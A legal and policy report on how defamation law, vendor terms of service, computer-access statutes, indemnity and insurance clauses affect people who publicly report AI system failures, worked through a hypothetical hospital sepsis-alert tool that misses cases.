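# Defamation, Indemnity and the Reporting of Suspected AI Failures

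## Who reports AI failures and what they risk

Anyone who says publicly that an AI system has failed is making a claim about a company's product, and several bodies of law apply to that claim. Defamation law lets companies sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Contract law holds people to promises they made when they bought, tested or worked on the system, which sometimes include promises of silence. Computer-access law limits how outsiders may probe the system, and indemnity clauses determine who pays when someone else sues. These rules are older than modern AI and have ordinary commercial uses, but they can also make it expensive to give an accurate warning.

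In this report, a reporter is anyone who alleges that an AI system failed, whether a user, researcher, employee or deployer. Members of the press are called journalists. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system. A deployer is an organization that uses the vendor's system in its own work, such as a hospital or a police force. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form based on a survey of 12 existing channels, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a real event in which the system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A reporter who alleges an incident therefore claims more than one who alleges a flaw, because the claim includes that harm happened and that the system caused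 it.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital licenses a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The vendor advertises that the tool catches 90 percent of cases, but the hospital reviews 100 confirmed cases and finds that it caught 67. A doctor at the hospital, a university researcher and a patient's family each consider speaking out. The review suggests that the tool has a flaw. If the family says that the tool's failure harmed their relative, they are alleging an incident, which the 67 percent catch rate does not prove.

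### What each reporter can see

A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot has the question, the answer and perhaps a screenshot, but not the model version, the hidden instructions or the safety filters that produced it. A patient's family sees even less, because the hospital ran the tool on their relative and they may not have known it existed.

An outside researcher can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times and count the answers, but only through an account that the vendor can close. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), researchers also cannot check the vendor's own safety tests, because companies do not release evaluations that others can reproduce. If a product is sold only to hospitals, a researcher may not be able to open an account at all, and depends on patient data that a hospital agrees to share.

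A hospital that deploys a sepsis alert tool knows which patients turned out to have sepsis, when alerts fired and which settings it chose, but it usually knows little about how the vendor built the model or how the tool performs elsewhere. Its doctors see their own patients and whatever the hospital circulates internally. An employee of the vendor may see complaints from every customer, and is often the only reporter who can say what the company knew. A journalist rarely sees any of this first-hand and has to assemble it from documents and from people who each saw only part of it.

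### Why a failure is hard to prove

A user who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot may be unable to reproduce it when the vendor asks for a demonstration. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. At temperature zero the output should be the same each time, but in practice it often isn't. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Engineers can force repeatable output by giving up roughly a third of a server's throughput, but hosted services do not guarantee repeatability.

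A language model can give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated, though the differences are often small. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24 percent of exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs on one model and 9 percent on another, but the outputs shared most of their words. Altering the prompt raised those rates to 57 and 27 percent. A user's report of a failure may therefore be accurate even if the vendor cannot reproduce it, though seeing the failure once does not show how often it happens.

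The model may also have changed in the meantime. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the company's safety documents. One product name, deepseek-chat, stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 access points every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details.

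The vendor holds the records that would settle many of these disputes. On a hosted service, the vendor's logs show which version and filters handled a request. Abraham and Bucknall point out that any version name returned with the answer is the vendor's own assertion. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access route and the user's location to fix a flaw, but a user may be unable to supply half of these details. The logs might equally show that the vendor was not at fault, but a reporter generally cannot force the vendor to produce them without a lawsuit or a regulator's demand.

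Even with complete records, people could still dispute whose failure it was, as a real counterpart to the invented sepsis case shows. Epic Systems, an electronic health record company, sells a sepsis model, and a study published in 2021 found that the first version missed two-thirds of cases. Epic replied in a statement printed by TechTarget that the researchers had ignored the fine-tuning needed before real use and had picked a threshold that flagged many patients. The company has also told Becker's Hospital Review that each organization chooses its own threshold score.

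That reply suited Epic, but later evidence gives some support to part of it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one system would have had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many patients even if the software worked correctly. All four systems had also fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so both the vendor and the hospital had shaped the tool in use. Performance also depends on the patients, and the model did worse at the large referral centers, where cases are more complex. User error may also play a part, since a tool that reads vital signs from the record will give late alerts if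 staff enter them late.

The way a model is evaluated can also change the conclusion about how well it works. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same Epic model scored 0.86 when the researchers judged it once per hospital stay and 0.62 when they judged every prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If the 100 cases are a fair sample, the tool's true catch rate at this hospital is probably between about 57 and 75 percent, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for catching 67 rather than the advertised 90. But the vendor and the hospital may be counting different cases. Epic advises against relying on the second version of its tool in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, which removed 30 percent of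 sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the invented vendor's 90 percent rests on a similar exclusion, and 25 of the hospital's 33 missed cases fall under it, the tool caught 67 of the remaining 75, or 89 percent. The hospital's count would then be right, the advertisement would be roughly right by the vendor's definition, and a reporter who had called it a lie would be in trouble.

The vendor could also dispute which cases were "confirmed", since automated sepsis criteria don't always match doctors' reviews of the charts. Or it could question whether an alert counts as detecting sepsis if it arrives after treatment has begun.

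### Four kinds of legal exposure

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to others, that damages the reputation of a person or company. The speaker must also have been at least negligent, according to *Defamation*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Trade libel is a false statement about a product's quality that causes its seller financial loss. It is harder to prove. Under Utah Courts' *Model Utah Civil Jury Instructions, Second Edition* (2018), the seller has to show a specific monetary loss and that the speaker knew the statement was false, though some other states accept ill will in place of that knowledge. A statement whose gist is true supports neither claim. "The tool caught 67 of the 100 cases we reviewed" is about a product, while "the vendor lied to hospitals" is about a company and could lead to a defamation suit. Plaintiffs who are public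 figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Techdirt reported that the US Supreme Court turned away a challenge to that rule in mid-2026. Journalists are the most exposed because they publish to the widest audience. The gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter, for example, sued VICE over its coverage. A family posting online faces the same law, usually without an editor or an insurer.

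Someone who promised confidentiality can breach that contract even if the disclosure is accurate, unless a whistleblower law or some other rule overrides the promise. Employees, such as the hospital doctor, are most at risk because their employer can dismiss them as well as sue. The hospital may also have made promises to the vendor about performance data. Researchers and ordinary users are bound by terms of service, which they often accept with a click. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. A vendor may also be able to act without going to court. In a March 2024 post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a group of AI researchers warned that companies could suspend accounts, often with no formal appeal, and that the risk of losing access might be enough to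 deter researchers.

Unlawful access concerns how the reporter got the evidence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes unauthorized access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Outside researchers carry most of this risk, because finding a flaw often means making a system do things its terms of use forbid. The Knight post noted that security researchers had already been targeted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that OpenAI, in its dispute with *The New York Times*, had characterized the newspaper's testing of its model as hacking. Some vendors promise not to sue over good-faith research, but the Stanford HAI brief found in 2025 that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. In the hospital case, a researcher who analyzes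 records the hospital lawfully shared faces little of this risk, but borrowing the doctor's login to test the tool on made-up patients would increase it considerably.

Indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses from specified claims, and deployers such as the hospital have the most at stake in it. Suppose the vendor has agreed to pay if patients sue the hospital over the tool. Such promises often come with conditions, such as that the hospital admit nothing and let the vendor run the defense. If the hospital then announces that the tool missed a third of its sepsis cases, it gives patients' lawyers useful evidence and may give the vendor grounds to withdraw its cover. A hold-harmless clause, by which one party agrees not to hold the other responsible for specified losses, can leave the hospital paying for a flaw it did not create. Both problems can arise even if the vendor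 sues no one and does not dispute the report. The doctor and the researcher may be affected only indirectly, when the hospital's lawyers ask them to wait before reporting.

### Chilled reports and deterred falsehoods

A chilling effect occurs when fear of legal consequences stops people from making lawful, accurate reports. The idea comes from US free-speech law, where it describes how rules against unprotected speech can also discourage protected speech. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man who sent hundreds of messages to a musician, lists three fears that the Supreme Court thought caused the effect: that speakers will misjudge their own words, that the legal system will make a mistake, and that they will face legal costs whatever the outcome. The hospital doctor could reasonably have all three fears, because the doctor may have overlooked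 an exclusion in the vendor's figures, a jury may misread the statistics, and even a successful defense can be financially ruinous.

The Court had made a similar point in 1964 about critics of public officials. In *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, reprinted by Teaching American History, it reasoned that if critics must guarantee every fact, some will withhold a criticism "even though it is, in fact, true".

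By contrast, the law deters false accusations deliberately. Later the same year, in *Garrison v. Louisiana*, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court distinguished "calculated falsehood" from honest criticism. Vendors have an interest in that protection, and so do patients when the tool is medical. Epic argued in a statement to TechTarget that its model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients in the critical study who might otherwise have been missed. If that is right, a false report that persuaded hospitals to switch the tool off would harm patients as well as Epic's sales.

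Nobody can check the accuracy of a report that was never made, so the two effects are hard to tell apart from outside, and the size of the chilling effect is hard to measure. The threat of liability improves the report if it leads the doctor to spend a month finding out how the vendor arrived at 90 percent and then publish a more careful account. But the doctor might do the same work, find that no exclusion explains the gap, and say nothing because a lawsuit would cost more than a house. Other hospitals would then go on relying on the 90 percent.

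## Reading the contract before speaking

A promise of silence can cover even an accurate report, so the doctor and the researcher in the sepsis case need to know what they have agreed to before they say anything. The documents that matter may include the hospital's contract with the vendor, the doctor's contract with the hospital, and the agreement the researcher probably signed to get the patient data. The patient's family may have agreed to nothing, and a contract generally binds only those who accepted it.

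Hospital software contracts are usually private, but AI companies post terms online that contain many of the same kinds of clause. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one set for individuals and another for businesses and developers. The terms for individuals are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on October 8, 2025. The terms for businesses and developers are the OpenAI Services Agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version of the OpenAI agreement to January 1, 2026. A hospital that signed in the summer of 2025 may still be working under the May 2025 version, because in it OpenAI promised that most updates would not affect order forms that customers had already signed.

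### Clauses that restrict testing

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, including some things that are legal. This creates a problem for safety researchers, who have to ask a chatbot how to build a weapon to find out whether it will explain. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of them banned the methods that researchers had used to expose flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Cohere was more permissive, allowing deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the result responsibly.

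Reverse engineering means working out how a product is built by taking it apart or studying its behavior. OpenAI bans attempts to discover the "source code or underlying components" of its services. Its 2025 business agreement extended the ban to "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers. Counting how often a chatbot is wrong doesn't seem to fall under either phrase. Trying to reconstruct the chatbot's hidden instructions might, because they are arguably an underlying component.

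Bans on automated querying matter more to a researcher who wants to ask the same question a thousand times. Individual ChatGPT users may not "programmatically extract data or Output", and Anthropic bars individual users from reaching Claude "through automated or non-human means" without a developer key or explicit permission. The usual solution is to accept the business terms, under which automated queries are normal, and open a developer account, which lets a program send requests through an application programming interface (API). But the API and the consumer app may behave differently. As Longpre and colleagues point out, an outsider often can't tell whether the model, a separate filter or the user interface blocked a request. A failure rate measured through the API may therefore be wrong for the app the public uses.

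| Agreement | Whom it binds | Automated queries | Getting around safeguards | When the vendor may suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer, January 2026 | Individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | No automated extraction of data or output | Forbidden | It determines that the user broke the terms or that the use could cause risk or harm |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Organizations and developers | Allowed through the API | Forbidden | Any violation of the agreement or policies, a legal duty, or a security emergency |
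| Anthropic, consumer, October 2025 | Individuals | Only with a developer key or permission | Forbidden | At any time, without notice |
| Anthropic, business, as posted in November 2026 | Organizations and developers | Allowed through the API | No separate clause, but the usage policy applies | It reasonably believes that the customer broke the rules or that the service is at risk, among other grounds |

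Vendors have good reasons for these bans. A request for weapon instructions looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal types it, and a competitor can copy a model by collecting its answers. If someone breaks the rules, the vendor's easiest response is to close the account. OpenAI can also skip arbitration and ask a court for an order to stop unauthorized use or abuse.

OpenAI has tightened its business terms since 2023. An older version of its *Business Terms*, whose wording matches the November 2023 text, did not mention bypassing safeguards in its use restrictions, although customers also had to follow separate usage policies that could cover the same conduct. OpenAI could suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of those policies. The 2025 agreement allows suspension for any violation, and ConductAtlas lists policy violations among the grounds for suspension in the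 2026 version, without the words "repeated or material."

### Clauses that restrict publication

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists criticism or publishing test results among its use restrictions. OpenAI also gives users whatever rights it holds in a model's output, so someone who receives a dangerous answer can generally publish it without asking. Anthropic does the same, but only for users who have complied with its terms, so it might have an argument against a tester who broke them. Both companies ban using output to build competing models. A university that only publishes scores is unlikely to breach that ban, but a rival laboratory that also trains on the answers probably would. Other vendors' terms may be stricter, since Abraham and Bucknall found some that restrict benchmarking itself.

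One clause in Anthropic's consumer terms comes closer to restricting criticism. It forbids using the service for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it or others to "any liability, damages, or detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read broadly, that could cover a user who collects Claude's worst answers for a critical article. The word "reasonably" would not help this user much, because even an accurate article can damage a company's reputation. On a narrower reading, the clause concerns how people use the service, not what they later say about it. Anthropic seems more likely to close the user's account than to sue.

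Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have different terms, which cover complaints to the company itself. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* bans misuse of the company's reporting and appeals processes, including "manifestly unfounded submissions". A vendor that receives many junk reports needs a rule like this. An honest mistake should not count as manifestly unfounded, but a user with only a screenshot might worry that it will.

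The business agreements also require the customer to keep confidential any information that the vendor labels confidential or that the customer should reasonably understand to be confidential. For a hospital, that might include an unpublished validation study or emails about known faults. The duty does not cover information the customer develops independently. Such a clause therefore probably doesn't cover the hospital's own finding that the tool caught 67 of 100 cases, but it may cover an explanation of the 33 misses that relies on the vendor's internal documents. Anthropic more explicitly treats a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's own confidential information.

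The consequences of a breach depend heavily on the contract's terms. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can seek a court order as well as damages, and customers concede in advance that money alone would not repair the harm. The agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but not if a party breaches confidentiality or a customer breaks the use restrictions. Damages are usually capped at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to willful misconduct, and a vendor would probably argue that deliberate publication qualifies. Under Anthropic's terms, both limits still apply to a breach of confidentiality. A hospital that had paid $200,000 over the year could owe Anthropic at most that amount in damages, whereas OpenAI might be able to claim lost sales with no fixed limit.

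A customer's duty of confidentiality may continue after the contract ends. Anthropic lists confidentiality among the obligations that survive termination. OpenAI's 2025 agreement omits it from the equivalent list, so a former OpenAI customer may have more freedom to speak, although termination does not cancel obligations that have already accrued.

The 2025 agreement also has a publicity clause that bars either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A hospital that names its supplier when it announces a failure has arguably made such a statement, even though the clause appears beside a rule on logos and looks like a marketing term. Leaving the name out would reduce the risk, but other hospitals then couldn't tell whether they were using the same tool. Anthropic's publicity clause places no such limit on customers. Anthropic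 may name them as customers unless they opt out, and it asks them to consider in good faith any request for a quote that it can use publicly.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the other party, even when the criticism is true. It can cover more than a confidentiality clause, which normally exempts information that is already public. A doctor bound by a non-disparagement clause could breach it by repeating an unfavorable figure from a published study. Such a clause might appear in a negotiated software contract, a legal settlement or an agreement that an employee signs on leaving.

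Evaluators who depend on a vendor's cooperation may also have to show it their findings before they publish. A right to comment is very different from a right to approve. Thirty days for comments would probably improve the sepsis report, because the vendor could point out any cases that the researcher counted as missed but the vendor's definition excludes. If the vendor had to approve the report, it could block publication even after the researcher had corrected the count.

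The rules on advance notice were unclear in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether and when to tell companies before publishing. In computer security, testers usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. OpenAI had a publication policy that welcomed outside evaluation of its products. When Longpre's team emailed to ask how this fitted with the bans in the company's usage policy, OpenAI did not reply. OpenAI still requires users to follow its publication policy, so a researcher has to read it as well as the main terms.

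### Losing the account

Account suspension can deter a researcher as much as a lawsuit, partly because the vendor has to prove so little. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to limit or end access if it suspects a violation. ConductAtlas reports that the current version took effect on November 12, 2026, and added a warning as a possible first step. In a lawsuit, a vendor would have to convince a judge or arbitrator that the researcher broke the contract, and the researcher could often keep working in the meantime. After a suspension, the researcher can't resume work until the vendor is persuaded to restore access.

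Losing account access can disrupt more than the project that caused the trouble. A doctoral student who tests a chatbot for dangerous medical advice may need the same account for two unrelated papers. By the time the vendor restores access, it may have replaced the model, leaving the student unable to repeat the original test. Researchers who study search engines or social media can often use public material, but Longpre and colleagues note that the leading AI models require an account and that their answers are not public.

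A researcher who lost access unfairly would probably recover little. OpenAI caps its liability to individual users at $100 or the fees they paid over twelve months, whichever is greater, and Anthropic uses the same formula with six months of fees. Anthropic accepts no liability for a business customer's losses from a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with the most cases at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity but described one case. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts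 hard to open. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research.

Researchers told the team that they had adapted to the risk. Some chose milder subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection, and it leaves out anyone who had given up on the research. The team also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their account explains well how suspension can deter research, but it can't be used to estimate how much research the threat has prevented.

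Some researchers can avoid the problem by studying models they run on their own computers. Meta's Llama models were popular because the company could not stop an experiment by closing an account. But studying Llama provides little evidence about a flaw in ChatGPT or in a hospital's sepsis tool.

Appeals have become somewhat easier since 2024, when the team found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic now tells users that they can appeal a suspension or termination. Under its policy, it may also grant access with adjusted safeguards to people who apply through programs such as its Cyber Verification Program. Still, the vendor makes the first decision on the appeal and chooses whom to admit to its programs. A ChatGPT user who loses an appeal can go to arbitration, but OpenAI first requires an attempt to settle the dispute informally,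 which can take 60 days.

### When a clause does not hold

Sometimes the contract contains the exception. Both companies' consumer terms ban reverse engineering only where the law allows such a ban. The business agreements let a customer disclose confidential information when the law requires it, though the customer normally has to tell the vendor. So the hospital can report a patient's injury if a law requires it to. A voluntary letter to a regulator is less clearly covered, because no law requires it, and the writer may have to rely on a whistleblower statute.

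Courts can also refuse to enforce a promise of silence that conflicts with public policy, and they may well do so when the promise would hide a danger to patients. But it is hard to predict how a court will weigh that danger against the vendor's interest in its secrets, and the reporter may find out only after being sued. Separate rules on gag clauses in health software may settle the question for some hospital tools. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, an unenforceable term should change only as much as necessary, so a court might narrow a sweeping ban instead of striking it out.

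A researcher may win a ruling that a vendor cannot punish them for publishing and still lose their account, because the ruling does not necessarily oblige the vendor to keep them as a customer.

### What the doctor and the researcher should check

The doctor should start with the employment contract and the hospital's policies on outside statements. The doctor did not sign the vendor's contract, but the hospital may be responsible for what its staff disclose, as it would be under OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms. That gives the hospital a reason to discipline the doctor even if the vendor never complains. Under its agreement, OpenAI could also ask the hospital to suspend the account of a user who broke the rules, and could suspend the account itself if the hospital failed to act promptly.

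Opening a separate account to test a chatbot may not keep the doctor's work private. If the doctor registers with a hospital email address, both OpenAI and Anthropic may link the account to the hospital's account, and the hospital's administrator may be able to see what the doctor typed. The consumer terms may not apply either. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's current business agreement also covers ChatGPT for Clinicians.

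The doctor should also check whether the vendor permits the use that went wrong. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, prohibit users of ChatGPT for Healthcare from relying "primarily or solely" on its output for decisions about a patient and from using it to analyze medical images or heart tracings. A doctor who reports that it misread a heart tracing is therefore admitting to a use that OpenAI had excluded. The report could still be worth making, because other doctors may be doing the same thing, but it should mention the restriction before the vendor raises it.

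The researcher's most important document is probably the agreement that gave access to the patient records. If it lets the hospital approve publications, the hospital can block the study's publication, and it might do so to protect its relationship with the vendor. The researcher can more easily negotiate to replace approval with a right to comment by a deadline before signing than after finding that the tool missed 33 cases. If the hospital passed on documents from the vendor, the researcher should find out which ones are confidential and try to reach the same result without them.

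A researcher who also tests a commercial chatbot should use a developer account for automated queries and ask for written permission before trying to get around safeguards. It is also worth saving every prompt and output during the work, with the date and the terms that applied. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI generally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination, so a researcher without copies could lose the evidence along with the account.

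## Working out who pays if a report leads to a claim

If a patient sues the hospital because the sepsis tool gave no alert, the hospital's contract with the vendor determines how much of the cost the hospital can pass on, and on what conditions. The hospital's lawyers will therefore want to read the contract before anyone publishes the review.

### How contracts divide a loss

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform, and a disclaimer excludes any warranty that the contract does not state. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. An indemnity mainly covers claims by outsiders, such as patients, and often pays for lawyers as well as damages. Contracts often pair it with a hold-harmless clause ("indemnify and hold harmless"), so the first thing to check is who is making the promise to whom.

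None of the AI companies whose standard business terms are discussed here offers to cover patient injuries. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI did the same in its 2025 agreement, and so does SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the company behind the Grok models, in its *Terms of Service* (2026). All three cap most other liability at twelve months' fees.

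The customer's promises to the vendor can be broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers have to cover claims related to their own applications or content, and content appears to include the model's answers. If a hospital built a sepsis alert on an OpenAI model and a patient sued both companies, the hospital might have to pay for OpenAI's defense as well as its own. SpaceXSI's customers cover claims arising from anything they build on its service. Anthropic asks for less, but its customers still cover claims related to the data they put in, which for a hospital would include patients' records.

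Warranties give the hospital little more protection. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise accurate output. OpenAI and SpaceXSI promise that their services will broadly match the documentation. But if Grok falls short, SpaceXSI only has to try to fix the fault or, if it decides a fix is impractical, let the customer end the contract with a refund of unused fees. The customer must report the fault within 30 days of discovering it and give any help SpaceXSI reasonably requests to reproduce it. Reproducing the fault could be difficult if the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

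Wider contract data shows a similar pattern. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack cites figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, showing that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38 percent capped the customer's. Only 17 percent of the AI contracts included a warranty tied to the documentation, compared with 42 percent of online software contracts generally. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, so these percentages are best treated as rough.

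Individual users usually have even less protection. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services and found that all six disclaimed responsibility for the quality of the service, even for paying users. Users may also owe the vendor money. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that requires Claude users to indemnify Anthropic for losses related to their "breach or alleged breach" of its terms. A user who got around a safety filter to demonstrate a flaw might therefore have to pay before anyone had proved a breach, although a court could limit the clause to claims by third parties. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), the coding service Replit asks its users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform.

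### The hospital's bill

The invented hospital has an indemnity for patient claims only if it negotiated better terms than these standard ones. National Law Review advises customers to consider asking for an indemnity against inaccurate outputs, but warns that vendors may refuse. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing to tie liability to outcomes and vendors are resisting some of these demands.

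Suppose the vendor agreed to indemnify the hospital. The hospital pays the vendor $400,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's total liability, including the indemnity, at one year's fees. A patient sues only the hospital and wins the full $2.5 million claimed. Leaving aside insurance and legal fees, the vendor pays $400,000 and the hospital pays $2.1 million. If the hospital's public statement forfeits the indemnity, the hospital pays all $2.5 million, so the statement costs it $400,000, or 16 percent of the claim.

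The cost of forfeiture depends on how good the indemnity was to begin with:

| The vendor's indemnity | Hospital pays if the indemnity holds | Hospital pays if it forfeits the indemnity | Cost of forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property claims only | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Patient claims, up to one year's fees | $2.1 million | $2.5 million | $400,000 |
| Patient claims, up to three years' fees | $1.3 million | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
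| Patient claims, without a cap | Nothing | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

A hospital that negotiated cover for patient claims has a stronger financial reason to keep quiet than one on standard terms, which has no such cover to lose. Higher liability caps for particular claims are fairly common in negotiated deals. Legal Evolution, a publication about the legal industry, found these separate caps in over 32 percent of negotiated agreements but only about 6 percent of vendors' own forms. Indemnities were among the obligations they most often covered.

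The cap limits what the vendor owes the hospital, not what it might owe the patient. A patient who never agreed to the contract could sue the vendor directly, which might reduce the hospital's share. But the patient would have to know that the tool existed.

### A report as evidence

If the hospital's review identifies the 33 missed cases in March and a patient is harmed in June, the patient's lawyer can use the review to argue that the hospital knew the tool was unreliable and kept using it. The review is weaker evidence for a patient harmed in January, because it doesn't show what the hospital knew then. It also doesn't prove that an alert would have saved that patient.

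The hospital would still have this knowledge if it kept the review private. Lawyers can often demand internal documents once a lawsuit has begun, although state laws may protect some hospital quality reviews. Publication mainly makes a lawsuit more likely, since a family may not otherwise learn that the tool missed their relative. If two more of the 33 patients won claims of the same size, the hospital would owe another $5 million. The vendor's $400,000 would already be gone if the cap applied to all claims together. For a hospital deciding whether to publish, the risk of more claims probably matters more than losing the indemnity.

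### Conditions on the vendor's help

A vendor that has agreed to pay for a claim has good reason to want early notice and control of the defense, because the hospital could otherwise concede a weak case at the vendor's expense. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, Anthropic's terms and SpaceXSI's terms all require the customer to report a claim promptly, cooperate, and let the company paying for the defense run it. ConductAtlas (2026) found that OpenAI's August 2026 text still included its rule on sole control of the defense.

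These duties concern claims, so a hospital that publishes its review before any patient has complained has not obviously broken them. A statement is riskier once a patient's lawyer has written to the hospital. If the hospital says "The tool caught 67 of the 100 cases we reviewed", it reports a finding that would probably come out in the lawsuit anyway. But saying "The tool's failure killed this patient" concedes causation, which the vendor may have wanted to dispute by arguing that the patient arrived too ill for an earlier alert to help.

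The consequences depend on the contract's wording and the governing law. Anthropic is released from its indemnity only if late notice or a failure to cooperate "materially prejudices the defense". SpaceXSI makes notice, control and cooperation conditions of its indemnity, but requires prejudice only for late notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement imposes the duties without stating what happens if the customer breaks them. A court might then ask whether the statement harmed the defense, or it might enforce the condition more strictly. California law applies to Anthropic's US customers and Texas law to SpaceXSI's.

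None of these agreements expressly forbids a customer to admit fault in public, and they protect the customer from a settlement that would make the customer admit fault. Negotiated contracts may contain an explicit ban, so the hospital should look for phrases such as "make no admission" and check whether the ban applies before anyone has made a claim.

A truthful report can also reveal that the hospital had already lost its indemnity. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that an indemnity may depend on following the product instructions exactly. If the hospital skipped the vendor's recommended tuning, a careful account of the 33 missed cases would probably mention it. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer ignored safety features, and its service terms state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

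The vendor could also bring its own claim over the publication. SpaceXSI treats "performance information relating to the Services" as its confidential information, even if it isn't marked as such. A hospital that tested Grok could argue that its results fall under the exception for independently developed information, but it would have to prove this. SpaceXSI's liability cap does not cover breaches of confidentiality, and the company might also claim lost profits by arguing that the publication was willful misconduct.

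The link between indemnity and silence is an inference from these clauses and from the advice a cautious lawyer would give. Mack's figures and the study by Pandit and colleagues cover only what contracts contain, so we do not know how many deployers kept a failure to themselves because of a clause.

### The hospital's insurance

Losing its insurance may cost the hospital more than losing the vendor's indemnity. Suppose the hospital faces a $2.5 million claim. Of whatever the vendor doesn't cover, the hospital pays the first $100,000 and its insurer pays the rest. With both protections, the vendor pays $400,000, the insurer pays $2 million and the hospital pays $100,000. If the hospital loses both because of a careless statement, it pays the full $2.5 million.

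Liability policies often forbid the policyholder to admit liability or settle a claim without the insurer's consent. As with the vendor's conditions, it is safer to state what happened than to say who was responsible. The hospital can ask for consent before it publishes, and should ask in writing. It should also check whether the policy requires it to report circumstances that could lead to a claim. If so, failing to tell the insurer about the 33 missed cases could also endanger the cover.

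Some hospitals' policies may exclude AI altogether. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that most older policies did not mention AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. But a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do.

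The ISO exclusions may not apply to the sepsis tool. They define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", and most people would not describe a tool that calculates a risk score that way. An insurer could still argue that an alert is a response. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that many insurers are adding broader, "absolute" exclusions to management and professional liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes one from the insurer W. R. Berkley that covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which would plainly include a sepsis alert.

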